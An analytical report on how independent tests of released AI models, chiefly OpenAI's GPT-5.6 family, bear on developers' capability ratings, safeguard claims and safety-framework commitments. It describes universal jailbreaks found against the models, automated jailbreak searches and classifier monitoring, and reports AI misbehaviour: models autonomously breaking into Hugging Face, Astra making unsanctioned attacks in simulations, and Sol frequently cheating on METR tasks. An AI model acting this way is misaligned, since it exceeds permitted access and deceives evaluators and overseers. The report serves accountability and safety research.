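# Independent tests of released AI models that contradict developers' capability and safeguard claims

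## Developer determinations and the outside tests that dispute them

Companies that build large AI models decide before each release how much harm the model could help a person do and whether its safeguards are good enough. After release, outsiders such as academics, security specialists, government scientists and reporters can test the model too, and some get results that do not match what the company published.

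The largest developers make these decisions under a safety framework, a policy that each company writes and publishes for itself. It ties levels of dangerous ability to the protections, or safeguards, that a model must have. A capability threshold is a level at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. A determination is the company's formal decision that a model has or has not reached a threshold, or that its safeguards suffice. Outside tests mostly provide evidence about whether a determination is correct. Adherence, meaning whether the company did what it promised in its framework, is a separate matter.

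### From capability tests to a system card

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 as a family of three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. A system card is a developer's public report on its safety testing. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, OpenAI rated all three models High in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical risk. It rated none of them Critical, the level above, and said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

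The levels come from OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Roughly, a High model makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and a Critical model opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release a High model once adequate safeguards are in place, but it has promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

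The process starts with tests of the model's full ability. Getting a model to show that ability is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Otherwise, a refusal to answer a virology question would be scored the same as an inability to answer it.

Most of these tests are proxies. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which it will suspect that the model has reached the real threshold. In biology, the High threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much more a novice who wants to make a known threat can do with the model than with other available tools. Besides red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and earlier laboratory studies, OpenAI relied on four sets of questions about practical lab work. Sol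 scored 55.5 percent on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The indicative threshold was 31 percent, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On open-ended questions about published lab protocols, Sol scored 43.5 percent, below the threshold of 54. The family passed three of the four sets, though OpenAI suspected that two of them had become too easy to tell strong models apart. It decided to treat the models as High as a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change that decision. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran three tests of protein and DNA design, and no model reached the indicative threshold on any of them.

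The High rating in cybersecurity was easier to decide, since Sol solved 96.7 percent of OpenAI's internal set of hacking puzzles. To rule out Critical, OpenAI ran a more realistic test, giving Sol large amounts of computing power and several days to look for weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software. Sol found credible leads but never produced a complete working attack, and OpenAI counted that failure as evidence against a Critical rating. OpenAI applied the same result to Terra and Luna, which are weaker on the smaller tests.

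OpenAI staff compile a model's test scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and may ask for deeper research. If the model is rated High, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it and how well each one works. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

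OpenAI used several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. For Sol and Terra, it also built new classifiers that track the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the model is producing it. OpenAI can also ban accounts, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted users.

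OpenAI then tested the safeguards. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. The company also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of prohibited tasks. The best one it found initially let an attacker complete 10 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, but none after OpenAI's fixes.

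This procedure has changed since July 2026. By August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage from research to public release. Anyone checking the GPT-5.6 decision has to compare it with the older document.

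### Three kinds of claim

The GPT-5.6 ratings contain claims of different kinds, and an observation that sinks one of them can leave the others untouched.

"Not Critical" is a claim that the model cannot do something. In principle one clear success refutes it, but failures cannot prove it, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. The gap between what one tester finds and what a more thorough tester could find is called the elicitation gap. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and calls its own evaluations a lower bound on what the models can do. In practice, refuting the rating would take more than one success because the bar for Critical is so high. In cybersecurity, a model must either produce working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out entire novel attacks given only a general goal. An outsider who got Sol to break into one such system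 would have shown that OpenAI's test understated the model's abilities, but not that Sol is Critical. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is evidence of this sort, but it is hard to interpret. According to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to Sol together with an unreleased model, which makes Sol's part hard to separate out.

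"High" is closer to a claim that the model can do something. The best evidence against it would be a fair trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. A low benchmark score from an outside tester is much weaker evidence, since careless elicitation also produces low scores. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' biological tests, Ho and Berg (2025) argued that high scores are ambiguous too, because question sets leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They considered a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk.

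OpenAI's wording also makes its determinations harder to contradict. The company treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology as a precaution, so a trial that found no uplift would make the precaution look unnecessary without making anything OpenAI said false. OpenAI claimed even less about a later model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity and had not yet made a final determination. It is hard to see what outside evidence could contradict that statement.

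Claims about safeguards are the hardest to disprove. A single jailbroken answer from GPT-5.6 doesn't contradict OpenAI, because the company never said that nobody could get prohibited help from the model. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Narrow jailbreaks, which unblock a single task, worry it less in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new trick for each one. Strong evidence against OpenAI's claim would therefore be a universal jailbreak that takes little time and few resources to find, works on the released product, leaves the model's ability intact, and lasts through a long task before monitoring or an account ban stops it.

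Even then, someone has to decide how easy it can be to bypass safeguards before they count as inadequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 document, criticises the standard for High safeguards as vague and the level of assurance needed to meet it as very unclear. That criticism seems right, and the vagueness is a problem for OpenAI as well as its critics, because a company can hardly show that it has met a standard that isn't clearly defined.

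### Who tests, and what they can reach

Journalists and many academics test the public app or website, where all the model's safeguards are switched on. This works well for testing the safeguards but poorly for measuring ability, because a refusal hides what the model can do. A university group or security firm can test more extensively through the API, the interface programmers use to send requests from their own software. It lets testers run thousands of trials and attach their own tools, though the developer's classifiers may still be running.

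Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. OpenAI guards the weights of GPT-5.6 against theft, so outsiders can test it without filters only if OpenAI gives them access to an unfiltered version. SecureBio tested Sol with the biological content filters disabled. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has run cybersecurity tests on OpenAI models with the classifiers disabled, which OpenAI says is a way to measure underlying capability. Results from tests with safeguards disabled don't show what a member of the public could do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the institute itself has cautioned readers about this.

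Two testers who name the same model may also have tested different things. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna while the July versions stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding tool, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. A tester who then wrote about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have meant either version. Each product or interface through which people reach a model may also have its own safeguards.

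Ho and Berg point out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra safety work, and they suggest that third parties may deserve more trust. Third-party testers include the non-profits METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Irregular, a security firm, tests models for offensive hacking ability. Rival companies also run tests, and because they may gain from a competitor's embarrassment, their findings should be checked but not ignored. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon reportedly found the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

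### Testing by invitation and testing without it

OpenAI invited many of these outsiders to test GPT-5.6 before its general release. Four private red-teaming organisations started on 3 June. They used a special connection that showed them how the classifiers had labelled each attempt and the monitoring system's reasoning about it, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

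UK AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix them, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI still released the model, and it published these findings in the system card.

METR's invited test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no figures that METR considered robust. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR tried to estimate the length of task that Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR still agreed with OpenAI that Sol falls short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, a category in which OpenAI had rated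 the model below High.

After a model is released, testers can choose what to study and whether to publish without anyone's permission, though they usually have poorer access than the invited testers had. The invited tests are still the natural comparison because they show what the developer already knew. If a university group had found a universal cybersecurity jailbreak in GPT-5.6 that September, for example, OpenAI could not have been surprised, since UK AISI had told it to expect more of them, and the finding would bear on whether the word "sufficiently" was justified in July. If a result went well beyond anything the invited testers saw, the new testers might have been better at elicitation, tested a different snapshot, or reached the model through a surface with weaker safeguards.

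Later tests can also examine the system that actually shipped, which invited tests sometimes miss. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That left later testers to check whether the fixes worked. Ho and Berg add that third parties often have no access to the newest models before release.

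The two kinds of testing overlap somewhat. A government institute that tests by invitation can also publish its own findings outside the developer's system card. UK AISI did this on 28 September 2026, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Wrong determinations and broken commitments

If an outside team refuted one of OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6, that would not by itself show that OpenAI had violated its framework. In the framework, OpenAI mostly promises to take certain steps: run the evaluations, weigh the evidence, put safeguards in place, and publish the reasoning. A company can take all of these steps in good faith and still reach the wrong answer because its testers missed an ability. A company that skipped the tests and correctly guessed that its model was harmless would have broken its commitments,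 but no outside test of the model, however thorough, would reveal that.

The biology ratings show how loosely a model's rating depends on the indicative thresholds. OpenAI rated Sol High although it missed one of the four thresholds for that rating. The framework permits this because the Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence as a whole. By the same logic, an outsider who pushed Sol past one of the three indicators for Critical would have given the group a reason to investigate further, but would not have shown a breach.

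OpenAI is easier to hold accountable for its response to such a finding than for the original mistake. Under the framework, it reassesses its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve. If it gets reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it checks that evidence and reviews whether the safeguards are still sufficient. Dismissing a sound outside result could therefore breach the framework even if the original mistake did not.

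OpenAI handles suspected noncompliance through a separate channel, in which employees can raise concerns and the company investigates. The evidence is also mostly internal. It consists of the Capabilities Report, the full Safeguards Report and the record of the advisory group's reasoning. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the public a summary of the Safeguards Report that left out the details useful to attackers. Ho and Berg had the same problem when they reviewed developers' biological evaluations. For most tests other than the public benchmarks, they could do little more than take the companies at their word.

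## What safety frameworks and laws require of testing and safeguards

Companies often revise their frameworks, so anyone who accuses a company of breaking its own rules needs the version that was in force at the time. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it had also used in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its rules more often. From May 2025 until 24 February 2026 it followed version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It then rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and amended it four times in less than five months. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in mid-November. The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 therefore falls under version 3.3, although the change log lists no change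 from version 3.3 to 3.4 in the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Version 3.0 covers decisions it made in the seven months before that. Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

OpenAI and Anthropic make promises on the same subjects but in quite different terms:

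| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model | Match the effort expected of attackers, and argue that the model is well short of the threshold | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk |
| Safeguards against misuse | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Withstand persistent attempts at misuse | Keep protections at least as strong as the existing ones |
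| After release | Check evidence that safeguards are failing, and review whether they suffice | Repeat the full assessment after a set amount of progress | Publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose departures from the last one |

### How hard a developer must look

OpenAI bases its testing effort on what an attacker could do with the model. Its testers should use the model's strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). They should also account for the access attackers will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers should retrain the model as someone who downloads it could.

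OpenAI promised only to test with the best methods it had at the time. If an outsider got a much higher score from GPT-5.6 with a free scaffold that was already popular in July 2026, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's testing fell short of its own standard, but the same score from a scaffold invented in October would not be. If a model is proven to have deliberately underperformed on OpenAI's tests, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI's listed response is to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

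Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned using 1 percent of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous one. In October 2024 the company replaced these numbers with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers, saying that specific methods go out of date quickly.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the old rules and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests had finished three days late. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. An outside tester who got higher scores might have suspected weak elicitation but could not have confirmed it without the company's records.

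The rule has been looser still since February 2026. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds. It is hard to see how a test score could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, since a team can make a significant effort and still miss a capability.

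Google DeepMind also relies on judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that combine a systematic search for risks, a comprehensive analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. An outsider who disagreed with one of these decisions would have few fixed rules to cite. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, calls the revision an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin and accountability to outsiders limited.

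### What the safeguards must achieve

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company's safeguards against weapons misuse, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and putting significant obstacles in the way. It expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse for many questions.

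This standard is fairly easy to apply to an outside finding. As with GPT-5.6, a single prohibited answer is weak evidence, but a universal jailbreak that takes few resources and keeps working would show that the safeguards don't meet the standard, at least if the answers were accurate enough to be useful.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to block dangerous requests and answers. It also promises to keep its other protections, including red-teaming and payments to people who report jailbreaks. A measured decline in robustness from those first classifiers would break the promise, but outsiders probably can't make the comparison because they would need the original system. A jailbreak that works equally well against the old and new classifiers would not be a breach. If ordinary users could reach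 a version of the model with no classifiers, that would be much stronger evidence of a breach. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters, so a tester would have to confirm that the account wasn't exempt.

Anthropic recommends a more ambitious standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that access to its products or stolen model weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably requires safeguards that are hard to bypass reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. If a universal jailbreak kept working for a long time, Anthropic would fall short of its expectation but would not have broken a commitment.

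The larger change is in what Anthropic does when the risk is too high. In version 2.2, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It now promises to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and commits to delaying a model only in certain cases, such as when it has a highly capable one and clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This changes what an outside test can show. In January 2026, convincing evidence that a released Claude model carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe would have contradicted Anthropic's commitment, whereas in March the same evidence would mostly have obliged the company to explain its decision.

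OpenAI's wording, "sufficiently minimize", is vaguer, but its framework does describe how to argue that a safeguard is good enough. For every plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI should be able to support at least one of three claims: that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A jailbreak counts against only the first claim. OpenAI can still answer that its monitoring would have caught the attacker, and a tester who stops after the first successful reply has no evidence about whether it would have.

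The third claim matters most for models that OpenAI does not release to the public. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and attacking software weaknesses, only to selected customers it had vetted, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A jailbreak would add little, because the model is designed to help with such work. Testing whether someone who had not passed the vetting could gain access would be more useful.

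OpenAI's framework also suggests measuring the resources red-teamers need for a successful attack, the time the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, and the number of accounts an attacker can open undetected. Outsiders can measure some of these too. But the framework contains no passing thresholds, and OpenAI sets them case by case for each safeguard. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI states that its focus in cybersecurity is to make malicious use at scale harder. By that standard, the resources needed to repeat an attack matter more than whether someone managed it once.

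The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. An outsider who measured a drop in protection would therefore need to check whether OpenAI had announced one. Lowering the requirements for this reason without announcing it would breach the framework.

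According to a third-party summary by ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before any broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. A successful jailbreak might expose a flaw in that argument, but it could not show that the company skipped the approval.

### What happens when new evidence arrives

OpenAI's framework requires it to check evidence that safeguards are failing, but sets no deadline. It also doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw a model while it investigates, or to publish its conclusions. For GPT-5.6, the company made a more specific promise to reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people report them. If a tester reported a jailbreak in July and it still worked in October, that would be decent evidence that OpenAI hadn't kept this promise, but a new jailbreak in October would not be.

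Some events require a new assessment even if no one has complained, including a significant change in how OpenAI offers the model, such as letting customers retrain it, and an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

Under its older policy, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of accumulated training improvements. The newer policy uses Risk Reports, which cover all the company's public models. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it must either keep to that description or track any deviation and report it, generally in the next report. If a tester finds the safeguard missing, nobody outside the company may know for up to six months whether Anthropic has breached its policy or is about to disclose a change.

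Anthropic also promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers are not meant to assess substantive outcomes, but they could catch skipped steps that outside testers can't see.

OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may change these duties. The company disclosed the rewrite on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 document makes the group's review a fixed step before release. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to loosen this rule, but the answer could matter a good deal for a model released late in 2026.

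### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The best-known accusation that OpenAI broke its framework came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, rather than from a test. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but that treating it as High activated the associated safeguards. Within days, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI appeared to have left out some of those safeguards.

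The missing safeguards concerned misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

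OpenAI and its critics can both cite the framework's text. One table lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model might escape its controls. The safeguards column calls for misalignment protections for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. In a second table, the row on long-range autonomy lists a misalignment report as a potential response for any model that is High in any category. OpenAI's reading is possible, since a safeguard might be pointless where the risk it addresses is absent. But the wording seems to favor the critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

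OpenAI's framework accepts a lack of autonomous ability as one possible argument that a model's misalignment safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could more easily have agreed that the requirement applied and made that argument in a report, using the same evidence. The dispute over the wording would then hardly have mattered.

No test of GPT-5.3-Codex could have settled the dispute. If an outside team had watched the model fail at every long task it tried, The Midas Project's complaint would still have stood, because it read the rules as making autonomy irrelevant. If the model had succeeded, OpenAI would have lost its main factual defence, but it could still have said that it judged the evidence honestly in February. Testing also could not have shown which safeguards OpenAI had in place or whether it was using the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project did make an argument from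 capability, pointing out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The group's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a launch.

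The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that the models' autonomy was no longer in doubt. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, also reported a dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought that they had, on a plain reading of the definition. He also thought the wording might give OpenAI a way out, because one route to Critical involves exploits "of all severity levels" and nobody outside the company knew whether the attack met that condition. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the rating.

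In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced the update two weeks before rating Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the rating to further evidence and evaluations, and says that it requires stronger safeguards. To show that OpenAI had broken its promise to halt, a critic would need to know when it concluded that the model was Critical, what safeguards it had specified by then and whether development continued in between, none of which hacking tests on the finished model would reveal.

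### When breaking a framework is unlawful

For years, safety frameworks were voluntary, and the main consequence of breaking one was embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Nolan reported that fines could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

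Johnston called the law's minimum requirements low, since a company may choose its own plan and change it when it needs to. The law may also reward vagueness, because a company that promises little is harder to catch breaking its word than one that promises a lot. A prosecutor could check whether Anthropic kept its promise of classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but would have very little to check in a promise of significant effort.

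A breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be a breach of the document that California's SB 53 applies to. Anthropic says that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the words, and that separate compliance frameworks address SB 53's definition.

The definitions also differ in scale. SB 53 concerns incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, a threshold far below the one for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. If an outside team showed that a model could help someone cause $2 billion of damage, the finding could matter under the law but fall outside the harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

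Outside tests may have the most legal force under the ban on misleading statements, because they can show that a product lacks a filter the company has publicly said it has. They can't show whether a committee met, and establishing whether the public statement was false when the company made it would still require an investigation.

The EU's AI Act has required large developers to adopt a safety framework since August 2025. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Those audits could be the most relevant of these measures to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, if the auditors can see the internal records.

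State officials have also put pressure on OpenAI without taking enforcement action. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states sent the company a letter demanding transparency about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In the letter, the Iowa Attorney General accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

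## Outside benchmark tests that found more or less capability than claimed

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it and compare the score with what the developer claimed. In biology, outsiders have mostly reported more ability than developers acknowledged, while the best-known challenges to developers' claims about puzzle-solving and hacking reported less than claimed.

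### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory problems. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, they recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them sent in more than 500 questions drawn from their own work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process, and the researchers threw out any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The final test has 322 questions and leaves out general cell biology and a small amount of virology that the researchers considered too hazardous.

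To get a human score, the researchers gave virologists questions in their declared areas of expertise. The virologists had not written or reviewed those questions and could use the internet, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. On the questions matched to their specialities, o3 beat 94 percent of the virologists, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81 percent, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75 percent.

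The experts' low scores in their own subject are puzzling. Each official answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while the models are surprisingly good at it. The test compares the models with experts working alone, though a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues. The researchers also noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and they began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

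OpenAI had released o3 days earlier. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached the High threshold in any category, including biology. That does not strictly conflict with the VCT result. The threshold, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and the VCT researchers tested no novices. SecureBio concedes that a person needs some expertise to ask such detailed questions, but thinks that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can teach a beginner enough to ask them.

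Still, OpenAI later set a 31 percent threshold for GPT-5.6 on SecureBio's virology questions. If those questions are about as hard as the ones o3 was given, o3 would have easily exceeded that threshold. That would have been a reason to examine o3's biology capabilities more closely, but Ho and Berg found that the biology section of its system card was substantially shorter than those for two earlier OpenAI models.

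AI Frontiers argued that companies were starting to set the thresholds so high that a real virologist, who has enough skill to cause serious harm, might count as "not concerning enough". OpenAI's 31 percent threshold fits that description, since about four in five experts would score below it. But a virologist also has hands-on skill and a laboratory, which a model can't give anyone, so a model with an expert's score isn't obviously as worrying as the expert.

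The VCT researchers sent their results to the major developers months before publication. Chow reported the responses in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI acknowledged the paper in a February memo and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards such as input and output filters. Anthropic included VCT scores in its system cards without proposing specific mitigations, and Google declined to comment. The AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* made the stronger claim that xAI had added safeguards because of the paper, but the newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, helped create the test.

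OpenAI said the new biological safeguards it released with o3 and o4-mini flagged and blocked 98.7 percent of unsafe conversations from a thousand hours of red-teaming. The figure doesn't account for users who reword a blocked request and try again, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI added these safeguards even though, by its own rating, the models did not need High safeguards. Later in 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

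### RAND's case against the 2024 models

Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for RAND, an American policy research institute, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that even older models were dangerous. They examined GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. Wilkins, in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, quotes their conclusion that such models "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development".

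They mainly disputed the idea that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for an explosive in 2011 without formal training. They also reviewed past efforts to write down how scientists construct pathogens. From these cases they listed "elements of success" that a language model can describe. They then questioned the three models about one test case, recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

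The developers had rated these models very differently. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o did not advance the creation of biological threats enough to reach even its Medium level, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, according to its *o3-mini system card*. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its ASL-3 protections, which it first activated when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B.

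Some outside researchers agreed with the developers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues don't really rebut this conclusion, because accurate instructions matter only if the user couldn't have found equally good ones elsewhere. The Norwegian case has the same problem. It suggests that an untrained person can master difficult technical work from written sources, but the man in that case did so in 2011, without a language model.

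The VCT gives their argument some independent support. GPT-4o beat 53 percent of the virologists and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, so at least two of the three models could give practical advice at roughly an expert's level. Neither study tested whether a novice could use that advice in a laboratory.

### Richter's test of four chatbots

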